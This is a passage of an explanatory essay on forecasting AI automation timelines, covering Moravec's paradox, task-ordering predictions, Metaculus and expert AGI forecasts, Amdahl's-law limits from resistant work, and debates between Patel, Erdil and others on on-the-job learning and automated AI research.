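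| Writers | 3.8% | Early | Fluent prose, with no agreed test of its quality |
| Chief executives | 1.5% | Early, in part | A simulated vending business earns far less than a good strategy would |
| Car mechanics | 59% | Late | Robots fail at most tight fits |
| Plumbers | 35% | Late | The same |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% | Late (surgeons) | Models answer many written medical questions, but robots lack the dexterity |

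Frey and Osborne's figures refer to whole occupations, and no occupation in their table has disappeared, so the fair comparison is between the orders in which they and Erdil expected automation to happen. Erdil's order has clearly been more accurate for individual tasks so far. A forecaster using the 2013 table would have expected a machine to fix a car long before one proved a famous theorem.

Erdil's predictions were easier to make, since by December 2024 models already wrote prose and code and produced images. The prediction about mathematics was bolder, and the Riemann proof came 23 months later. The prediction about science has come true only for problems with checkable answers, since expert reviewers were still rejecting AI agents' research papers in November 2026. Erdil had warned that data on management would be scarce, and AI's progress there has lagged. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026),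 a test of 108 long office tasks on a computer, such as assembling an expense claim from emails, bank records and a policy document, the best model finished only 20.6%. Among the models whose results the benchmark broke down by task length, none finished any task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes.

It is too early to score the later half of the list. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Newman (2026) wrote in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that physical AI was mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. The results since then also come from tests, but they improved so fast in the autumn that AI could still master simple repair work before some kinds of management, which would make the middle of the ranking wrong.

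### Whether anyone has tested the paradox

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who sees a large and growing gap between checkable and open-ended work, thinks these comparisons prove very little. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), he argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems researchers choose to work on.

Tasks can be easy or hard for people, and easy or hard for AI, which makes four groups. Thousands of tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, are easy for both, and nobody writes papers about them. Many others, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and they get little attention because nobody makes progress on them. The interesting tasks are hard for only one of the two. Football is easy for people and hard for AI, so it makes a good research goal, while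 searching the web is hard for people and easy for AI, so it makes a good product. Anyone who looks only at these last two groups will see a strong negative relationship between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for AI.

The effect can be large. Take 100 invented tasks, 25 in each group, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. Now suppose that researchers ignore 20 of the 25 tasks that are easy for both and 20 of the 25 that are hard for both. The correlation among the 60 tasks they discuss is

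(5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30) ≈ −0.67

A strong paradox has appeared although none existed among the original tasks.

Whether the same tasks are hard for people and models can depend on which tasks are compared. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) reports a small experiment in which people and three leading models were given 100 puzzles, 20 each of five kinds. It measures difficulty by how long people took and how many reasoning tokens the models used. Within a single kind of puzzle, those that took people longer mostly took the models more tokens, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes took the models the most effort and people less than average.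 This reversal would not have appeared if the sample had contained only Sudoku. People and models could solve these puzzles reliably, so the results compare effort, not the limits of ability.

*OSWorld 2.0* found that human and AI difficulty tend to agree on office work too. Of the tasks people rated hard, 76.3% were hard for the AI agents, compared with 44.4% of the tasks people rated easy. Human difficulty is therefore a useful guide to AI difficulty within one kind of work, whereas Moravec was comparing very different kinds.

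Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be recent, he suggests, but it builds on what animal brains had learned long before, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to acquire. The programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules. In law or medicine, AI is limited by the lack of a quick way to check its arguments and by what anyone knows, and so are human reasoners. This gives a rival rule, that AI masters closed domains early and open ones late, which has done at least as well as Erdil's on mathematics, research and management. The rule doesn't predict when AI will be able to do a plumber's work, but Narayanan warned that the paradox gave false comfort about robotics, where a breakthrough could come at any time, and robot scores jumped eight months later.

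His argument that researchers choose interesting problems can explain why the paradox looks like a law covering all tasks. But it can't explain why proving theorems has gone so much better than handling objects, since researchers have worked hard on both since the 1960s. Forecasters also don't need a rule for every conceivable task, only for the much smaller set that people are paid to do.

### What a fair test would need

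A list like the one Schaal used solves part of the problem, because a labour department wrote it without regard to what AI researchers find interesting. A fair test would draw tasks from it at random and publish the sample before anyone had the results. People who didn't know how AI had done on each task would rate its difficulty for humans by an agreed measure, such as the training time needed to reach a professional standard. The organisers would also have to settle what counts as success, including how reliable and how expensive the machine may be, and who judges it. If nobody attempted a task, they would need to keep it in the sample and pay somebody to attempt it, or the selection effect would return.

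About 85 independent tasks would be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.3 in four tests out of five, but tasks of the same kind aren't independent. Wang and colleagues' negative result comes almost entirely from differences between five kinds of puzzle, so for this purpose it is closer to five observations than to a hundred. A good sample would need dozens of different kinds of work, and ratings on rival measures too, such as how much data exists and how quickly someone can check the result. Otherwise the evolutionary rule could succeed simply because evolved skills are the ones nobody has recorded.

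Nobody has run such a test, but Schaal's scores are public and date from October 2025, so anyone could check them against what AI learns to do afterwards.

### When a new method arrives

Claims that a task's form put it out of AI's reach have often proved wrong, usually when a new training method came along. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until after 2012, when neural networks trained on graphics chips made object recognition far better. Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind these networks already existed when Moravec published his book. Conversation and common sense stopped being examples when text prediction scaled up. The claim that a robot needs its own recordings is now weakening for slow tasks that don't require much precision.

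Each of these predictions was based on a real obstacle for the methods of the day. For example, nobody could write down the rules for recognising a cup, and nobody ever did. The mistake was to assume that the obstacle came from the task rather than the methods. Predictions based on limits that don't depend on the learning method, such as results that take years to arrive or facts missing from the record, deserve more trust.

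Predictions about the order in which AI would master tasks have held up better than claims that it could never master some of them. Machines have been better at formal reasoning than at handling objects since the 1970s, whether they used hand-written rules, deep learning, text prediction or reinforcement learning. That is reasonable evidence that they will master manual work such as plumbing late. But it is only one comparison, and finer rankings have changed with nearly every method. For example, Moravec expected social skill to be among the last abilities machines would master, but it was one of the first things language models did well.

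The predicted order also doesn't show when AI will master each task. In his 2025 essay, Erdil tried to estimate a date from the same reasoning by asking how much computation it would take to find learning algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumed the amount lay between what AI developers had already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used, with every power of ten equally likely. If developers multiply their total by 1,000 by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but expected the true probability to be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The result depends almost entirely on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the same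 calculation would give 60% before halving, and the evolutionary argument gives no reason to prefer either limit.

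## How resistant tasks should change a timeline

Robots' inability to wire a socket doesn't affect a forecast of when AI will write most software, but it matters a great deal to a forecast of when machines will do all paid work. People call both forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) timelines, so a forecaster has to check whether the milestone includes any resistant tasks before adjusting the date for them.

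### What the milestone requires

The forecasting site Metaculus combines the predictions of its users, and more than 1,800 of them have answered each of its two questions about general AI. The easier question asks when there will be a "weakly general" system, which must pass for a person in typed conversation, do well on reading puzzles and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game. In the second half of 2026 its median date was 3 September 2027. The harder question requires a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine, high scores on knowledge and programming tests, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from the instructions. Its median was 8 November 2030.

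The easier question doesn't require a robot, so the 38-month gap roughly shows how much time Metaculus users think physical skill adds. The robot probably accounts for only part of the gap, because the other question also has a harder conversation test. The physical requirement is small too, since one successful demonstration is enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel leaves mainly physical occupations out of its definition of AGI. In the panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercial system counts as AGI only if it beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a survey from April to May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.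 Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The condition matters when someone quotes the date. Without it, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the experts reach even odds at around 2057. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

The milestone with no physical work is forecast to arrive 20 years later than the one that requires a robot. Different people made the two forecasts, but the milestones also have different requirements. The Metaculus question requires a robot to assemble one model car, while the panel's milestone requires AI to do every office occupation in the economy better than nine out of ten professionals, at a reasonable price. Breadth, reliability and cost can delay a milestone at least as much as the need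 for physical work.

Wording can also move a date without changing the milestone. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, including surgery, so respondents may have been thinking of work that is harder to automate.

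| Milestone | Physical work required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One robot assembles a model car | November 2030 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | None | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| 2023 survey, every task | All of it | 2047 |
| 2023 survey, every occupation | All of it | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the last two rows reflects confusion, so a forecaster who adjusts either row for robotics may be correcting a much smaller error than the one already there.

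### When a milestone needs several kinds of task

Suppose the milestone is an AI that could take over an electrician's firm. It would have to write the quotes and keep the accounts, do the wiring, and decide which jobs and apprentices to take on. Say the chances that AI can do these three kinds of work by 2035 are 80%, 50% and 40%, respectively. The milestone is reached only when AI can do all three.

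If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them by 2035 is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%

If AI can already do the rest whenever it can choose the apprentices, the chance is 40%. It can't be higher, because the firm can't run without the hardest part.

The truth is usually in between, because the same things drive progress on all three: money, chips and better learning methods. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a general acceleration, which would raise the three chances to 100%, 90% and 80%. For the overall figures to come out the same, they would have to be about 71%, 33% and 23% without it. Then

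0.3 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8) + 0.7 × (0.71 × 0.33 × 0.23) ≈ 25%

Needing several abilities at once also pushes back the median. If three abilities are independent and each has the distribution that Metaculus users gave general AI, with a median of November 2030 and a 75% chance by October 2036, the chance of having all three by October 2036 is 0.75³, or 42%. The median date for having all three is therefore later than October 2036.

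This calculation is easy to misuse. Anyone can split a milestone into ten steps, give each a cautious 70%, and multiply them to get 3%. The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier ones have happened, and if AI already runs the accounts and does the wiring, 40% for hiring apprentices is probably too low.

There is also the opposite case, where any one of several routes is enough. A robot might learn to insert plugs from more recordings, from a general model that writes commands, or from a cleverly designed gripper that makes the skill unnecessary. With independent chances of 40%, 30% and 20%, at least one works with probability

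1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 66%

An obstacle to one method is therefore a weaker reason for delay than it looks.

### How much the resistant part slows the rest

Some forecasts are about pace, such as how much AI will speed up drug development. Here the resistant part sets a ceiling. If a share s of the work resists automation and AI does the rest f times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/f)

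However large f gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share that resists | AI does the rest 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Whether 5% or 20% of the work resists makes little difference to the overall speed-up while AI is only twice as fast as people on the rest, but the resistant share largely determines the speed-up once AI is a hundred times as fast. Early speed-ups are therefore poor evidence of how large the speed-up can eventually get.

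The share s has to be a share of elapsed time. Clinical trials might take a small part of the working hours in a drug programme but seven of its ten years. Then s is 0.7, and a perfect AI chemist would only cut the programme to seven years. But s can change. Kapoor and colleagues use this example and complain that people stop at the bottleneck instead of asking whether testing can be made quicker, for instance by doing some of it in simulation or by reforming the regulators. If the trials took four years instead of seven, the ceiling on the speedup, measured against the original ten years, would rise from 1.4 to 2.5.

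Once a machine can do a physical job, manufacturers still need time to build enough of them. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the forecaster Yann Riviere points out that making 7 million jobs disappear takes a lot of robots. Companies installed about 540,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that rate, installing 7 million would take about 13 years with one robot per job, or half that if each robot worked two shifts. Factories can expand, but a forecast of when robots will do a job has to include the time needed to build and install them.

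Metaculus users seem to expect a lot of resistant work to remain. Their median forecast is that the world economy will be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI, and they expect about 40% of the American population to have jobs then, compared with roughly 60% now. Only about thirty people answered each question, so this is weak evidence.

### The case that AI can't learn on the job

In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI would transform office work more slowly than his guests expected. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them.

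Patel's explanation was that models don't improve with use. A good video editor gets better over six months by noticing small things about what the audience likes. A model starts each session with the abilities it had on the first day, plus whatever notes somebody gives it. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were.

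In terms of the four conditions, this is partly a missing record (nobody has written down one particular podcast's taste) and partly a shortage of quick, reliable scores. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing the receipts, by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped there.

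He also thought that AGI would come either this decade or much later. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, and limits on chips, power and money would keep that from continuing past 2030. This is a reason for a forecast with a hump in the next few years and a long tail after it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that people and models differed in degree. A person at work notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same thing, but they were improving at both, and he expected AI to automate AI research before it learned from experience as efficiently as people. An *AI 2027* author replied similarly, and put even odds on flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028 instead of 2032.

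In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used the argument against the AI companies, which were buying practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He asked why anyone would bother if a system that learns like a person was only a few years away.

### The case that AI research comes first

In November 2026, Patel shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said most of a decade.

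He still makes the complaint about on-the-job learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models are worse than people at almost everything and can't be his video editor. But he now thinks that if AI gets very good at the narrow job of improving AI, it can find the missing learning methods itself and then learn to edit his podcast.

The argument depends on AI research being easy to check. Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve in a field where results are easy to check. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Sceptics such as Toby Ord reply that models prove theorems but don't come up with deep questions or open new fields. Patel thinks that matters less for AI research, because mathematicians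 want to understand, whereas an AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change to its training method lowers the cost or improves the model, and can run an experiment to find out.

He adds that improvements in AI tend to spread from one task to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models now help in many other fields.

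Cindy Wu objected on social media that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve it. She thinks turning vague ideas into measures that a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as prediction loss on text kept out of training, or how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also paid for an experiment that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs. The data had improved mostly through filtering and synthetic text, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

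Wu is right that the loss misses much of what reinforcement learning adds, and METR found Claude Mythos 5 poor at choosing which measures to aim for. But the video-game measure is good, because it tests learning speed directly and, if the game is really new, a model can't pass with memorised answers.

METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic falls well short of what Patel expects. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would give a factor of about 1.8. The overall estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't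 check much of the reasoning.

Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the speedup would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To reach 1.8, people would have to be doing the other 74% about a third faster with AI's help, which is believable.

His forecast needs a much larger speed-up, because he expects a single year to bring as much progress as the stretch from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took a little over six years. A sixfold speed-up is possible only if less than about 16% of the work resists. Those six years also included an enormous growth in computing power, which one year can't repeat, so the actual limit is lower. Choosing what to work on, waiting for large training runs and gathering data from the world would together have to fit within that limit,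 and nobody has measured whether they do.

### Longer estimates

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years for automating all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments and real-world data as well as ideas, so producing many more ideas would soon run into a shortage of the other two. He also expected a researcher's job to be about as hard to automate as other remote work, because it has the same messy details.

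He got his date partly from money. Wages for work that people could do from home come to roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. He asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, would reach that level:

- If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, in 7 or 8 years.
- If the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling, in something like 20 years.
- If it keeps adding $80 billion a year, as it had since early 2023, in about 250 years.

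All three lines fit a few years of data reasonably well. Erdil chose the middle one because booming industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

A second calculation gave a similar date. He estimated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second, around ten times the computation of all human brains together. He thought AI would at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaced, because the cost advantage of machines shrinks as they move on to tasks that brains do well. That advantage is enormous in arithmetic, around a thousandfold in translation, and under tenfold for the research assistants of early 2025.

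Erdil has since moved closer to his opponents. In the conversation Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, his median for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion in AI progress from software alone within three years. In 2025 he gave about 10% to a somewhat different version over a decade. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance within three years above 50% and thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027. Patel says the two agreed on more than he had expected.

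Another sceptic, Lambert (2026), accepts most of the premises but rejects the conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he expects AI to be a superhuman engineer of large computing systems within a few years, and thinks it could automate much of pretraining research in two or three. Training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, so AI agents can push both close to what the chips allow. But he expects this to produce cheaper and better versions of the same kind of model, with superhuman and economically valuable skill confined to mathematics and code.

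Lambert's distinction is useful because automated research would shorten some waits far more than others. Two milestones could both be ten years away at the present pace, but one might need eight years of developing better methods followed by two years of collecting real-world data, while the other needs two years of methods and eight of data.

| Milestone | Research at today's pace | Twice as fast | Six times as fast |
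|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years of methods, 2 of data | 10 years | 6 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 years of methods, 8 of data | 10 years | 9 years | 8.3 years |

Robot control is probably closer to the first row. Simulation, or a learner that needs as little practice as a child, could greatly reduce the data needed from physical robots, and companies can collect that data in parallel by buying more robots. Judging which café locations will do well over a ten-year lease is closer to the second row, and even Patel's argument gives little reason to expect a large speed-up there.

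### Working out the adjustment

A forecaster who has a date from a text-based trend, such as time horizons or prediction loss, can adjust it in five steps:

1. Write the milestone so that a stranger could check it. Say which tasks it includes, how reliable and how expensive the system may be, and whether one demonstration is enough.
2. For each kind of task, name which of the four conditions fails: encoding, records, learning from its own actions, or quick checking.
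3. Find a measured trend for that condition, and use it in place of the general one.
4. Widen the distribution to allow for trends that are young or disagree.
5. List in advance the observations that would move the forecast, and say by how much.

The trend data needed for Step 3 are often thin or missing. Time horizons on checkable software tasks have a trend going back to 2019, which Kinniment and colleagues extended to November 2026. Robot benchmarks have about two years of data, with a sharp bend in the last three months. For judgment about what is worth doing, there are a few tests and no trend. A forecaster can use a trend to shift the median, but without one has no basis for a particular delay and should leave the median roughly where comparable checkable work would put it, adding a long tail on the late side.

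Tasks with late feedback need separate treatment because a model may become competent long before people can confirm it. A model might choose café locations very well in 2028, but nobody could show this from completed ten-year leases before 2038. If the milestone depends on people agreeing that the system works, as the panel's definition does, the forecast has to allow time for at least one full round of results, unless early signs are enough to convince them.

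How much forecasts move is one guide to how wide the distribution should be. The median on Metaculus's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was June 2033 in October 2025, so it came forward by more than two and a half years within about a year. On the easier question, the median moved from June 2028 to September 2027 in a few months. Being sure of such a date to within a year therefore means claiming more certainty than the crowd's shifting forecasts support.

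The long tail also makes averages misleading, because a few very late dates make the average later without affecting the median. Metaculus users give a median of 2030 for the harder question but put a quarter of their probability after October 2036. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that question into a betting market and gives an expected date of 2036. The market had only a couple of dozen traders, so its estimate may also be wrong.

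As an example of the steps, suppose the milestone is that a household can hire a robot to replace a broken wall socket in a house the robot has never seen, as reliably as an electrician and for no more money. Checking the work is easy, because a cheap tester shows at once whether a socket is wired correctly. The conditions that fail are control at the moment of contact and the supply of recordings that include touch. The closest trend is performance on precision tasks in robot benchmarks, which did not improve for a year and then improved very fast for three months.

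Three months of data can't show which pace will last, so it is better to keep both. Suppose that the fast pace has a 40% chance of lasting and would make the robot 80% likely by the end of 2030, and that the slow pace would make it 15% likely. (These numbers are guesses.) The forecast is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 41%

Anyone extrapolating only the autumn results would have said 80%, and anyone relying on the older record would have said 15%.

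A good observation for the last step comes from Erdil, who expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Suppose this is 80% likely if the fast pace lasts and 25% likely if it doesn't. If it happens, the chance that the fast pace lasts rises from 40% to 68%, and the forecast for the socket rises from 41% to 59%. If 2027 ends without it, the forecast for the socket drops to 25%. Writing these numbers down now makes it harder to explain away either result later.

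Other observations worth watching for bear on other conditions:

| Observation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| A model finishes new video games in about as many hours of play as a person needs | Less need for large records, so shorter waits for most resistant work |
| A model does a small business's taxes from start to finish, which Patel expected by 2028 | Shorter waits for long office jobs with few checks along the way |
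| A model gets as much better at one job over six months as a new employee does | Shorter waits for work that depends on local know-how |
| Research at the leading laboratories speeds up fourfold or more | Less than a quarter of AI research resists, which favours Patel over Erdil |
| The speed-up stays near twofold while AI leads far more of the work | A large resistant share, which favours Erdil |
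| Models match experts on several hundred pairs of research proposals | Judgment without a score is no longer an exception |

Cheap hardware is a weaker sign. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, users give a 74% chance of a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Some humanoids already sell for less, so most of the uncertainty must be about the learning, and a robot could meet the wording by learning something as simple as waving. For the socket, a better sign would be a published success rate on tight fits in unfamiliar homes, with failures counted.
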